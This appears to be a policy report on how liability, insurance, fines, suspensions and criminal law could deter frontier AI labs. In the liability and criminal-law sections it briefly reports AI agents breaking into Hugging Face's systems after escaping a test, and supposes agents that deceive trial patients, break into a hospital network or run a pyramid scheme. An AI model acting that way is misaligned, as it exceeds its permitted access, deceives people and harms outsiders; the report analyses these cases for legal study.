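The European Commission expected the simplified duties to save companies at least €225 million a year, according to Eunews (2025). The Commission's *Simpler digital rules to help EU businesses grow* (2025) forecasts savings of up to €5 billion by 2029, but that figure covers a whole package of changes to digital law. Both forecasts come from the Commission, which proposed the changes.

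The amendment also postponed the duties on high-risk systems such as recruitment tools from August 2026 to December 2027. For AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, it moved them from August 2027 to August 2028. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) warns companies that the duties are unchanged. A delay can still save money if it gives officials time to finish the technical standards that companies need. Without those standards, each company has to work out what the law requires, perhaps with expensive lawyers. The European Commission gave this as a reason for the delay.

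But the delay could help established companies more than new ones. Orrick notes that most high-risk systems already on the market by 2 December 2027 will be exempt from the duties unless their developers substantially modify them. A start-up that launches a recruitment tool in 2028 would have to comply from the first day, while an older rival could keep selling its existing tool.

Shared testing could cut costs more directly. The amendment provides for a new EU-level sandbox, according to CADE's *AI Omnibus enters into force across the European Union*. ACT calls access to it "a promise, not yet a guarantee", because the entry requirements are still unclear. The UK's AI Security Institute already publishes its software for testing models for free, so a start-up doesn't have to write its own, though it still needs someone who can run the tests and interpret the results.

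### Could AI do the compliance work?

O'Keefe and Frazier usually disagree about how strictly to regulate AI, but they agree that AI will make compliance much cheaper. They expect AI systems to search other models for flaws, run safety tests, track changes in the law, write reports and correspond with regulators. Tasks that require a physical presence, such as guarding a data centre, would still need people.

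They suggest that legislators could pass a rule now with an "automatability trigger", so that it takes effect only once AI can do the compliance work for less than a set cost. Regulators could also accept a company's proper use of compliance software as evidence that it obeyed the law.

Cheap software would help small developers most, because a subscription could do the work of a compliance department they can't afford. It would do less to lower the cost of certification, which makes up about two-thirds of the German estimate. An outside certifier might use AI as well, but a start-up would benefit only if the certifier lowered its prices. The start-up would also need someone to check what the software sent to regulators, because it would probably remain responsible for any false report.

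A more serious problem with the trigger is that AI good enough to test other models for dangerous abilities may itself have some of those abilities, in which case the rule would start after the danger had arrived. Waiting seems reckless for a rule meant to prevent a catastrophe, though it seems sensible for routine paperwork.

### Do frontier labs support rules in order to shut out rivals?

In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of stirring up fear to obtain regulation that would benefit it and hurt start-ups. A lab with that aim should favour rules with high fixed costs and no exemptions, such as a licence for every model.

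The large labs have mostly sought lighter rules or backed ones that fall mainly on themselves, rather than rules that would burden small developers. Sam Altman of OpenAI proposed licences in 2023, but only for the most capable models, and in May 2025 he told senators that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous. OpenAI also asked the White House that year for relief from state AI laws. When California was considering SB 53, OpenAI asked the state to treat labs as compliant if they had accepted similar federal or European commitments. Anthropic endorsed the bill, whose heaviest duties fall on the large labs, including Anthropic. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models in 2025, while Meta refused.

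The companies and their leaders have also funded opposing political groups. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, helped fund Leading the Future, which campaigned against Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's RAISE Act. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a rival group that supports candidates who favour AI safety rules. Labs conspiring to keep start-ups out would be unlikely to finance each other's opponents.

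Self-interest can still explain much of this. The leading labs had already published safety frameworks before SB 53 required them, so the law required little new work from them and put more pressure on large competitors that had done less. Anthropic has also campaigned for tighter limits on selling advanced chips to China, which would slow Chinese rivals such as DeepSeek, although it says its concern is national security. Neither policy does much to exclude small American developers. OpenAI's and Anthropic's contracts are a more direct barrier, because they forbid customers to use the labs' model outputs to train competing models.

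Large companies can also gain from rules they never asked for. Frey and Presidente report that Facebook doubled its EU lobbying budget in 2017 and hired about 1,000 people in response to the GDPR. No start-up could have done that. When websites cut back on suppliers the following year, Facebook's and Google's shares of the remaining market rose.

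## Do private lawsuits reach the firms that regulators spare?

People harmed by an AI product can sue its maker without a prosecutor's consent, and no president can drop their case. Their lawyers also have a financial reason to pursue the largest companies. American injury lawyers usually charge nothing unless they win, and then take about a third of the money. Suppose a case costs a lawyer $1 million to bring and has a one-in-five chance of success. If the defendant is a frontier lab that would pay $30 million if it lost, the lawyer's fee would average $2 million. If a start-up with $300,000 in the bank caused the same injury, the average fee would be at most $20,000, and few lawyers would take the case.

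Private suits should therefore fall mostly on large companies, the opposite of the strong version of the prediction. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, considers this a flaw. His example is Manus, an AI agent that a Chinese start-up built on models from Alibaba and Anthropic. If a business used Manus in a way that injured someone, Anthropic would be the easiest company to sue, however little it had contributed to the harm.

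### Suits over suicides and delusions

In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI after her 14-year-old son, who had grown attached to one of its chatbots, killed himself. She also sued Google, which had hired the company's founders and licensed its technology in a deal worth about $2.7 billion. Character.AI argued that the First Amendment protected its chatbots' output. In May 2025 a federal judge declined to accept that argument at that early stage and let most of the claims proceed, including those against Google. The two companies agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and with families in three other states.

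The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had discussed suicide methods with their son. OpenAI denied responsibility, saying that he had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had urged him more than 100 times to seek help. Seven more suits against OpenAI followed in November, four over suicides and three over delusions or breakdowns. In December the estate of Suzanne Adams, whose son had killed her and then himself, sued OpenAI and Microsoft, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his delusion that she was plotting against him.

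In these cases the families sued the developer of the chatbot and, where they could, a richer company connected with it.

### Anthropic's copyright settlement

The largest private recovery from a frontier lab came from a copyright case, not a safety one. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors and publishers. A judge had ruled that it could lawfully train Claude on books it had bought, but not build a library from millions of pirated copies. The settlement covered about 480,000 works, at roughly $3,000 each. Copyright law allows up to $150,000 for each wilfully infringed work, without proof of loss. At that maximum, Anthropic would have owed $72 billion, far more than it could have paid.

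The payment was 1,500 times the largest fine California can impose for a violation of SB 53. Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that Anthropic's insurance did not cover the full payment.

Private claimants can obtain large sums from a lab. But copyright owners have unusual advantages, because the law sets damages for each violation and the victims can be identified from the pirated files. People harmed by a careless safety test would have to prove their losses and show that the test caused them.

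### What settlements leave undecided

The authors' settlement was public because a judge must approve any class action settlement. Character.AI and Google did not disclose the terms of theirs. A deferred prosecution agreement usually includes a published statement of what the company did, but a private settlement often reveals nothing about the company's conduct.

Settlements also prevent appeals courts from deciding questions that matter to later victims. Garcia's case might have established whether free speech protects a chatbot's output and when its maker is liable for a user's suicide. The next family must argue both points again. Ball notes that very few injury cases of any kind reach trial, so courts produce few precedents.

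Plaintiffs can still obtain evidence before a suit settles. In their copyright case against OpenAI, The New York Times and other publishers won an order requiring the company to hand over 20 million anonymised ChatGPT conversations. A private plaintiff with a court order may therefore learn more than California did from the subpoenas it sent OpenAI before suing.

### A suit to halt frontier development

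On 12 November 2026 four non-profits asked a San Francisco court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX from developing or deploying new models, as reported in Associated Press' *Advocacy groups sue Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX* (2026). Their lead lawyer, Matthew Platkin, is a former attorney general of New Jersey. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists building AI that improves itself and trying to develop superintelligence among the practices the non-profits call unlawful. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies heavily on the companies' own warnings, such as the Anthropic chief executive's estimate of a 25 per cent chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly".

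The non-profits are using the same unfair competition law as California's attorney general, but private parties cannot collect civil penalties under it. They must also show that they have lost money or property. The state's supreme court made this easier in 2023, when it let a doctors' association sue over staff time it had spent responding to an insurer's policy. The non-profits will find it harder to persuade a judge to stop much of an industry because of harm that has mostly not happened yet.

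Private suits can also penalize firms for being cautious. In September 2026, an antitrust suit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business of illegally agreeing to slow AI development, possibly harming paying subscribers, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI* (2026).

### Why Hugging Face did not sue

Hugging Face had an unusually strong claim after OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026. OpenAI admitted the break-in, and even Ball, who wants to protect labs from many suits, accepts that a lab should be liable if a model escapes from a test and harms outsiders.

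Hugging Face instead partnered with OpenAI to repair the damage. Slabe (2026), in *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm*, considers this rational for a smaller company that depends on the rest of the AI industry, and adds that a company may still recover its losses privately without suing. The damage also seems to have been limited, so a court might have awarded Hugging Face little more than its clean-up costs.

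In the most prominent AI accident so far, then, California sued the lab and the victim did not.

Other businesses have similar reasons not to sue. A company whose product runs on a lab's model could lose its supplier by suing, and switching models takes time and money. Some may not need to sue because, according to Sellers, Anthropic has promised indemnities (contractual commitments to cover certain losses) with no upper limit.

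### Arbitration and proof

Consumers may have signed away their right to go to court. OpenAI's terms require most American users to take disputes to a private arbitrator individually, unless they opt out within 30 days. If a product causes a million people to lose $50 each, a class action could recover $50 million, but hardly anyone would go to arbitration for $50. A Texas mother told a Senate subcommittee in 2025 that Character.AI had tried to force her into arbitration under terms her son had accepted at 15. She said those terms also limited the company's liability to $100, though the company denied asserting that limit in her case.

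Arbitration can become expensive for a company if enough customers demand it at once, because the company usually pays most of the fees. Amazon dropped its arbitration clause in 2021 after customers filed about 75,000 demands. Arbitration clauses also don't normally bind third parties, such as a company that an AI agent attacks.

Claimants must then prove that the AI caused the harm. Courts have traditionally treated suicide as the victim's own act, for which others are seldom liable. A troubled teenager may also have had many reasons for despair. Chat logs help because they record exactly what the chatbot wrote. It would be much harder to prove that a chatbot had helped someone make a biological weapon. The weapon would carry no trace of the advice, and the lab could argue that the attacker would have found the same information elsewhere.

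### When the harm is larger than the company

Lawsuits do little to deter a company that cannot pay the full damages, even if victims are certain to win. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) shows that a company treats any liability larger than its assets as if it were equal to its assets.

A start-up worth $10 million with a one-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $1 billion of harm would create $1 million of expected harm a year. It can lose only what it has, so its own expected loss would be $10,000 a year. A safeguard that costs $100,000 and halves the risk would prevent $500,000 of expected harm but save the start-up just $5,000, so a company that cares only about money would not buy it.

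A frontier lab is much harder to bankrupt. Anthropic could be worth more than $1 trillion when it lists on the stock market, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026). But some disasters cost more. The economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated in 2020 that COVID-19 would cost the United States $16 trillion. If an AI model helped start a pandemic on that scale, a $1 trillion lab could pay for at most a sixteenth of the damage. It would probably pay far less, because much of its value comes from future profits that investors would no longer expect.

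Private lawsuits over ordinary injuries threaten a frontier lab more than a start-up, but a large enough catastrophe leaves both in the same position.

### What insurers will cover

Insurance could make more money available to victims but, as Shavell explains, a company with few assets may not want it. If the $10 million start-up bought $1 billion of cover, 99 per cent of the premium would pay for losses that its victims would otherwise bear.

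Insurers have also become wary of AI. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to use standard wording to exclude harm caused by generative AI from general business policies. W. R. Berkley drafted a broader exclusion for policies that cover directors' liability or professional mistakes. These exclusions could hurt a small developer whose customers require it to carry insurance.

The largest labs also have trouble getting enough insurance. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million in coverage for AI risks, a fifth of what Anthropic paid the authors. In its IPO filing, Anthropic told investors that its policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" for AI incidents (Zeballos-Roig, 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*). It also said the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity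 or expertise to cover the harm from a catastrophe (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*).

Governments could require developers to buy liability insurance. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, finds that such a requirement tends to make companies more careful if insurers can observe their precautions, and less careful if not. It may also keep companies with few assets out of worthwhile activities. Requiring the same coverage of every developer could therefore drive out small ones, while the frontier labs bought whatever coverage was available.

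Another proposal would make frontier labs share the part of a catastrophe's cost that the responsible lab could not pay. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argues that this would give each lab a reason to reduce its rivals' risks, for example by sharing safety tools. American nuclear operators already have a similar arrangement, in which each site carries $500 million of insurance and all the operators contribute to a fund after a larger accident, for a total of about $16 billion. But five labs worth $1 trillion each could not pay for a $16 trillion disaster.

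### Paying for a catastrophe before it happens

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, proposes making companies pay for the risk of a catastrophe while they can still afford to. He starts with strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful. American law already applies this rule to unusually dangerous activities. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil compares frontier AI with blasting dynamite or keeping a pet tiger. Today, people harmed by AI must usually prove negligence, which means identifying a reasonable precaution that would have prevented the injury. Weil's *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* points out that current law does not treat a decision not to build the system as such a precaution.

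Strict liability does not solve the judgment-proof problem, so Weil adds punitive damages, which a court awards on top of compensation. The victim of a smaller accident would also receive damages for part of the catastrophic risk the company had taken. Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* describes a hypothetical AI system that runs a clinical trial and deceives patients into joining. Some become ill and sue. The deception suggests that the developer could not control its system, and such a failure might have been catastrophic in other circumstances.

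Each patient's punitive damages, S, would be

S = N × (CP ÷ CT) × (EP ÷ EA)

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| N | Expected harm too large or too final for anyone to compensate | $80 billion |
| CP | Compensation for this patient's injury | $2 million |
| CT | All the compensable harm expected from the company's conduct | $400 million |
| EP ÷ EA | How closely this type of injury is linked to the catastrophic risk, relative to the average injury | 1 |

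In the example, the chance of human extinction is one in a million. At $10 million for each of eight billion lives, that risk has an expected cost of $80 billion. The patient suffered 0.5 per cent of the compensable harm and so receives 0.5 per cent of that sum, or $400 million.

The last term, EP, adjusts the award according to how much precautions against the injury would also reduce the catastrophic risk. If measures that halve the chance of the injury also halve the catastrophic risk, EP is 1. If they reduce the catastrophic risk by only 10 per cent, EP is 0.2 and the award is a fifth as large. Without this adjustment, a lab might concentrate on preventing small, visible accidents and neglect the catastrophic risk.

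Nobody knows how to estimate N reliably. One expert might put the chance of extinction at one in a million and another at one in a billion, which would change the total from $80 billion to $80 million. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, concedes that such risks are very hard to estimate but suggests that tests of dangerous capabilities could help.

American courts would also resist such awards. They normally require malice or recklessness for punitive damages, and Weil knows of no precedent for basing them on harm that never happened. The Supreme Court has held that the Constitution rarely allows punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation, and the patient's award would be 200 times. Legislators could drop the malice requirement but couldn't simply remove the constitutional limit.

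Weil also acknowledges that his scheme would work poorly if companies expected few smaller accidents before a catastrophe. He would therefore require developers to carry more insurance for models with more dangerous capabilities. Most small developers would then need little, but the plan would still depend on insurers being willing to cover the frontier labs.

Shavell also shows that strict liability can make a judgment-proof company less careful than negligence does. Suppose the $10 million start-up could spend $150,000 to cut the chance of a $1 billion accident from 2 per cent to 1 per cent. Under strict liability it pays for an accident whether or not it was careful, so the safeguard saves it 1 per cent of $10 million, or $100,000, and it doesn't spend the money. Under a negligence rule a careful company owes nothing, so the safeguard saves it 2 per cent of $10 million, or $200,000, and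 it spends the money. This assumes that courts can tell what proper care is, which is optimistic for frontier AI. Weil's rule therefore suits wealthy labs better than small developers.

### Certification in return for protection from suits

Ball, who later advised the Trump White House on AI, wants to protect certified labs from many private suits. He compares AI to electricity and telephones, noting that phone companies are not liable when a customer commits fraud by phone. He argues that if AI is used in nearly everything people do, holding developers liable for every misuse would make them responsible for much of the harm in society. He adds that victims in injury cases receive only about half of what defendants pay, compared with an estimated 85 per cent under the federal scheme for vaccine injuries.

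Under Ball's plan, a government commission would license several private bodies to set safety standards and audit developers every year. A developer that chose to join and met the standards could not be sued for injuries caused by other people's misuse of its models. It would lose that protection if it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

Under the plan, Hugging Face could still sue over agents that escaped from a test, and states could still bring consumer protection cases. The suicide cases are less certain to survive. OpenAI has already argued that Adam Raine misused ChatGPT, and a certified lab could make the same argument to claim protection.

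Developers might choose the most lenient certifier. To discourage this, Ball would let the commission revoke a negligent certifier's licence, and every developer it had certified could then be sued. But if one body had certified three of the five leading labs, the commission might hesitate to revoke its licence, much as prosecutors hesitate to seek a conviction against a company many others depend on.

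## Which penalties would still deter a company too important to close?

Because closing a frontier lab would be the heaviest penalty, the labs have little reason to expect it. Other penalties can be judged by whether an enforcer would dare to use them, whether they would change the lab's decisions, and whether they would avoid harming its customers and careful small firms.

### Why a milder threat can deter more

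In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), the law professor Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite describe enforcement as a series of increasingly severe steps. An agency begins with persuasion. If the company ignores it, the agency sends a formal warning, then seeks a civil penalty, then a criminal one, then suspends the company's licence, and finally revokes it. The agency escalates only as far as it has to and eases off when the company cooperates. Ayres and Braithwaite drew the steps as a pyramid because most cases should end near the bottom.

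A regulator's milder measures depend on its harsher ones, because a company that receives a request will consider what happens if it keeps refusing. Suppose a regulator asks a lab to spend $100 million on isolating its test systems. If the lab refuses, the regulator can fine it $1 million, and after that can only close it, which would cost the owners $100 billion. If the lab puts the chance of closure at one in 2,000, it will refuse, because refusing costs about $51 million on average, which is less than the cost of complying.

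Now suppose the regulator could also suspend one of the lab's products for a month, which would cost the lab $1 billion. If the lab thinks there is an even chance of a suspension, refusing to fix its test systems has an expected cost of more than $500 million, so it fixes them. The suspension is a hundredth as severe as closure but deters far more, and the regulator may never have to use it.

Ayres and Braithwaite warned that an agency whose only serious power is drastic will rarely be able to use it. California's frontier law has the opposite defect, because its penalties stop at $1 million per violation. Escalating penalties step by step also takes time, so if a lab's first serious breach could cause a catastrophe, the regulator needs the power to start near the most severe penalties.

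### Fines based on turnover or gain

A fine based on turnover grows with the company, and officials can read the turnover from its accounts. Under EU competition law, the European Commission can fine a company up to 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover. In 2018 it fined Google €4.3 billion over Android, its phone software, which was between 4 and 5 per cent of the group's revenue the year before. A court later reduced the fine to €4.1 billion. Google changed its contracts with European phone makers, but in 2025 the Commission fined it another €2.95 billion over its advertising business. These cases show that the Commission will impose large fines on a very large company, but they are weaker evidence that such fines deter it.

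A fine can instead be based on what the company gained from the offence. US federal law allows a criminal fine of up to twice the offender's gain, and Boeing's two penalties added up to exactly twice what prosecutors estimated it had saved. But a fine of twice the gain is enough to deter a company only if the authorities catch at least half of all breaches. The gain is also hard to prove. When a lab releases a model three weeks early, nobody can say exactly how many customers it would otherwise have lost to a rival.

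Legislators could let enforcers choose whichever amount is larger. In the EU, the maximum fine for model developers is never less than €15 million. Careful small firms would be safer under a law without such a minimum.

### Fines paid in shares

John Coffee, a law professor at Columbia, proposed in 1981 that convicted companies should pay fines in newly issued shares, which would go to a fund for victims. For a lab worth $500 billion, giving the fund a 2 per cent stake would amount to a $10 billion fine. The lab would keep its cash for staff and computing, so officials would have less reason to fear that the fine would cripple it. Existing owners would bear the loss, including managers and researchers paid partly in shares. A start-up with valuable shares but no cash could also pay without closing.

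However, the price of a privately held lab's shares is largely guesswork, and its founders might keep control through special voting rights no matter how many shares the company issued. If the government kept the shares, it would profit from the lab's success and have a new reason to protect it. Putting the shares in a nonvoting fund that had to sell them within a year or two would reduce that conflict. Coffee's idea has hardly been tried in criminal enforcement, so its effect on managers is uncertain.

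### Restricting part of the business

In February 2018 the Federal Reserve barred Wells Fargo, one of the four largest American banks, from growing beyond the $1.95 trillion in assets it held at the end of 2017. The bank's staff had opened millions of accounts without customers' permission. Customers kept their accounts and the bank kept lending, but the restriction stayed until June 2025, when the Federal Reserve was satisfied that the bank had reformed. Unlike a fine, the restriction cost the bank more the longer it took to reform.

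An enforcer could restrict a lab in a similar way by ordering it to withdraw one model. The Federal Trade Commission has ordered companies to delete models before. In 2021, it required Everalbum, a photo app company, to delete its face-recognition models. Few people depended on Everalbum's models, but a start-up that had built its product around a new frontier model might lose months of work if that model were withdrawn, even if the lab offered its previous version in the meantime. A few weeks' notice would help such companies, but the enforcer couldn't allow it if the model was too dangerous to leave running.

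Pausing one kind of training or testing hurts customers even less. A court might bar a lab from running hacking tests with reduced safeguards until an outsider confirmed that the test systems were sealed. Customers wouldn't notice, but the lab's researchers would have to stop this work while their rivals continued. This may be the easiest of these penalties for an enforcer to use.

Barring a lab from government contracts works only if the government is a significant customer. In November 2012 the US Environmental Protection Agency suspended BP from new federal contracts after the company agreed to plead guilty over the Deepwater Horizon oil spill. Although BP was one of the military's main fuel suppliers, the government was able to keep the suspension in place until March 2014, partly because existing contracts continued. The Pentagon also managed without Anthropic, but one judge called that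 exclusion retaliation. A contract bar therefore needs to follow a proven breach if it is to deter unsafe conduct rather than dissent.

Werle's model shows how fines alone can fail to deter a company too important to close. Werle also recommends that settlements require such a company to change its structure, for example by selling a problem business or redesigning a product.

These restrictions are partial only for a company with several products. Suspending a ten-person developer's only model closes the company. If an agency freely suspended small developers' models but hesitated to suspend a popular frontier model, the strong version of the prediction would come true.

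### One breach under three penalties

Suppose a frontier lab called Tarn has revenue of $50 billion a year and has promised to let outsiders test every new model's ability to attack computer networks. A rival is about to launch, so Tarn skips the test, releases its model six weeks early and gains $600 million. The authorities have a 25 per cent chance of discovering and proving the breach, so a penalty must cost Tarn at least $2.4 billion to cancel the gain.

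Officials might privately refuse to fine Tarn more than $500 million. They might instead impose the EU's maximum fine of 3 per cent of turnover, or withdraw the new model for 60 days while outsiders test it. Most customers would switch to Tarn's older model during a withdrawal, but Tarn would still lose $20 million a day after savings on computing, or $1.2 billion over the 60 days. It might lose another $1.8 billion from customers who left for good.

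| Penalty | Cost if Tarn is caught | Average cost | Tarn's average result | Effect on customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capped fine | $500 million | $125 million | $475 million gain | None |
| Turnover fine | $1.5 billion | $375 million | $225 million gain | None |
| 60-day suspension | $3 billion | $750 million | $150 million loss | They use the older model or a rival's |

Only the suspension makes the breach unprofitable, mainly because some customers never return. But if Tarn thought officials would impose a suspension in fewer than 80 per cent of proven cases, skipping the test would again be profitable on average. A fine of at least 4.8 per cent of turnover could achieve the same result as a suspension without disrupting any customers, but officials would have to impose it in full.

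### Can prosecutors reach the managers?

A lab's models keep running even if a judge sends one of its executives to prison, so officials have much less to fear from punishing an executive than from punishing the company. An executive also cannot treat prison as a business expense. The usual obstacle is proving what the executive knew, which helps explain why prosecutors charge individuals in only about a third of settlements with large companies.

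American food and drug law largely removes that obstacle. In *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of the head of a small drug company that had shipped mislabelled and substandard drugs, although he had played no personal part. The jury had failed to agree on whether to convict the company itself. *United States v. Park* (1975) extended the principle to the head of a large company. A court fined John Park, president of the supermarket chain Acme Markets, $250. According to Law Journal Newsletters (2016), the Food and Drug Administration had warned him about poor conditions in the company's warehouses, and he failed to fix them.

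Cadwalader's *The Responsible Corporate Officer Doctrine in the Wake of DeCoster* explains that prosecutors need to prove only that the defendant had authority over the part of the business where the violation happened. Officers can defend themselves by showing they were powerless to prevent the violation. The Clean Water Act and the Clean Air Act also cover responsible officers, according to Mondaq, but California's and New York's frontier AI laws do not.

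Prosecutors seldom use this power. The Food and Drug Administration announced in 2010 that it wanted more of these cases, but *No Walk in the Park* (Wasserstein and Ellison, 2022) reports that three authors in the medical journal *JAMA* could identify only a "handful" in 2022. Wasserstein and Ellison, who write for a law firm's blog, opposed the *JAMA* article's call for more. *The Responsible Corporate Officer Doctrine* (Bentivoglio, Bragg and colleagues, 2018) also describes the Justice Department's approach as cautious.

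The best-known recent defendants, Jack DeCoster and his son Peter, ran a family egg business. Each received three months in jail after the company's eggs caused a national salmonella outbreak in 2010. According to Faegre Baker Daniels' *A Little Knowledge Goes a Long Way* (2017), an appeals court upheld the sentences, which surprised the food industry because executives so rarely go to jail for safety violations. Slabe points out that the Supreme Court has mostly confined convictions without fault to regulatory crimes with modest penalties. Deterring the head of a frontier lab would probably take a longer sentence, which would normally require proof of fault.

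### Senior managers in British banks

Britain tried to solve the problem of proof by assigning responsibility in advance. Since 2016, a bank has had to get a regulator's approval for each senior manager and submit a statement of that person's responsibilities. If the bank breaks a rule in that area, regulators can fine or ban the manager for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent the breach. Parliament originally required managers to prove they had taken such steps, but moved the burden of proof to the regulator before the rules took effect.

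Few senior managers have received any penalty. Of 30 investigations into senior managers that the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) closed between January 2022 and 2024, two ended in a fine or public censure and 28 ended without formal action, according to FCA figures. None led to a ban. HSF Kramer (2024) reported that the FCA had 336 open investigations into individuals in 2024, 23 of them into senior managers. The law firm Linklaters calculates that there is about one open investigation for every 5,000 senior-manager posts. That ratio understates the risk at large banks, because since late 2019 the rules have also covered thousands of small firms, where investigations are rarer.

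The fines have also been small. After a failed computer migration at TSB in 2018 disrupted customers' banking, regulators fined the bank about £48.5 million and its chief information officer £81,620, according to Linklaters. A later case concerned the former head of Wyelands, a much smaller bank. A&O Shearman's *Former Chief Executive of bank fined for failing to take "reasonable steps"* counts this as only the third successful action against a senior manager for breaking the conduct rules. The case was unusual because he had at various times done the work of the chief executive, chief risk officer and chief financial officer, which made it easier to decide who was responsible. Enforcers will often have that advantage against a small company but seldom against a large one.

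Few cases could also mean that the rules work. Rundle (2021), in *The SMCR, five years on*, reported that clearer responsibilities had given many senior managers "a sobering incentive" to avoid breaches, although the kind of case the rules' designers had envisaged had not yet appeared. But *Is the Senior Managers and Certification Regime Changing Banking for Good?*, an academic assessment, concluded that "irresolute application" was holding the rules back.

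In July 2026 the FCA's *The Mills Review* argued that holding managers personally responsible could stop financial firms in an AI race from treating penalties as "a priced risk". It also expected this to become harder as AI systems act with less supervision, because nobody has settled which steps are reasonable for a manager who cannot follow every decision.

An AI version of the British rules could leave out the yearly certification of less senior staff, which large firms had complained meant thousands of assessments with little benefit. HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) sets a goal of halving the burden on firms. A bill to remove the certification requirement from statute was before the House of Lords in July, according to Simmons & Simmons' *SMCR+ View* (2026). The AI version could require each frontier lab to name a few people, such as those in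 charge of training, testing, security and release. A small developer would gain little from such a list, since it is already clear who runs a ten-person company.

### How the penalties compare

| Penalty | Would an enforcer dare? | Would it change the lab's decisions? | Who else might it hurt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turnover or gain-based fine | Yes, though often below the maximum | Only if it is very large or detection is likely | Small developers, if the law sets a high fixed maximum |
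| Fine in shares | Probably, but almost untried | Yes, if managers own many shares | Staff who own shares and did nothing wrong |
| Withdrawing one model | Only if customers have an alternative | Yes, especially if rivals gain | Start-ups built on that model |
| Pausing one kind of training or testing | More readily than withdrawing a model | Yes, if rivals can continue | People who would benefit from the research |
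| Barring new government contracts | Yes, if other suppliers exist | Only if the lab sells much to the government | Agencies that prefer the lab's models |
| Penalties on managers | Rarely so far | Yes, if managers believe the threat | Managers with a title but no power |

No single penalty does well on all three tests, but a regulator could combine several. It could start with a fine, then order a pause in the risky work, and then order the company to withdraw a model. It could also penalize managers for anything they concealed at any stage.

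### Why existing criminal law misses an AI system's conduct

If a lab's AI agent broke into a hospital's network, prosecutors might have nobody to charge, even though a person who did so deliberately would commit a crime. Most serious crimes require both an act and a guilty state of mind, such as intent. American law attributes an employee's crime to the company, and English law attributes a senior manager's, but an AI system is neither an employee nor a manager. Unless someone at the lab meant the break-in to happen, or was reckless under a law that punishes recklessness, no person or company has the required state of mind. Slabe concludes that no existing offence squarely fits what OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face.

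In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, Krook (2026) imagines a user who tells an agent to "make me lots of money". The agent sets up an illegal pyramid scheme and hires people online to run parts of it. The user did not intend a crime, the developer did not foresee one, and the hired workers may each know too little to be guilty. Krook examines the user, the agent, the developer and the workers in five such scenarios. Someone is clearly liable in only one of the 20 combinations, where a user deliberately orders a crime. The scenarios are invented, so the count doesn't measure how often such gaps will occur. English law is also reluctant to punish a failure to act, which makes it harder to convict a developer for leaving out a safeguard.

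### Treating AI as an employee

In *Algorithms Acting Badly*, Diamantis (2021) proposes closing the gap by extending the rule on employees to AI systems. A company would be treated as having committed an AI system's act if it had substantial control over the system and claimed substantial benefits from it. Signs of control include designing the system, monitoring it, and being able to modify, override or shut it down.

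Diamantis applies this to the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Arizona in 2018. On this view, the law would treat Uber as having killed her, because Uber had designed and monitored the driving system and could change it or switch it off. But prosecutors declined to charge Uber and instead charged the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

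Prosecutors would still have to prove fault. Diamantis would let courts infer a company's state of mind from its pattern of conduct, and would treat a company that uses AI the same as one whose employees act the same way. Otherwise, Diamantis (2019) argues, companies have an incentive to automate work to escape liability. Judges created the rule that makes companies liable for their employees' conduct, so they could extend it to AI without waiting for Congress.

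Control and benefit would be expensive to prove, as Diamantis concedes, and several companies may share them. If a start-up runs a sales agent on a frontier lab's model, the start-up gives it tasks and takes most of the profit, while the lab can retrain the model or cut off access. Both might be liable, but only the lab could easily afford to contest it. In *Vicarious Liability for AI* (2023), Diamantis later set out criteria for any such rule and found that most available liability models failed them.

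### An offence of failing to prevent AI harm

Slabe objects that a company's precautions do not affect its guilt under the employee rule, and that a pattern of misconduct may be hard to prove. Slabe would instead create a new offence. Prosecutors would have to prove that the defendant developed and deployed an AI system whose conduct caused harm above a threshold set by law, but not that the system or anyone else intended the harm. Deployment would include internal use, so the offence would cover a model that escaped from a test before release.

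The company would avoid conviction by proving that it had taken reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence to prevent its system from causing, or materially assisting, such harm. In effect, this is a negligence offence with the burden of proof reversed. Slabe justifies the reversal by noting that the company holds the evidence. A trial would examine the lab's safeguards in public, and a conviction could lead to an order to withdraw a model or to supervised probation.

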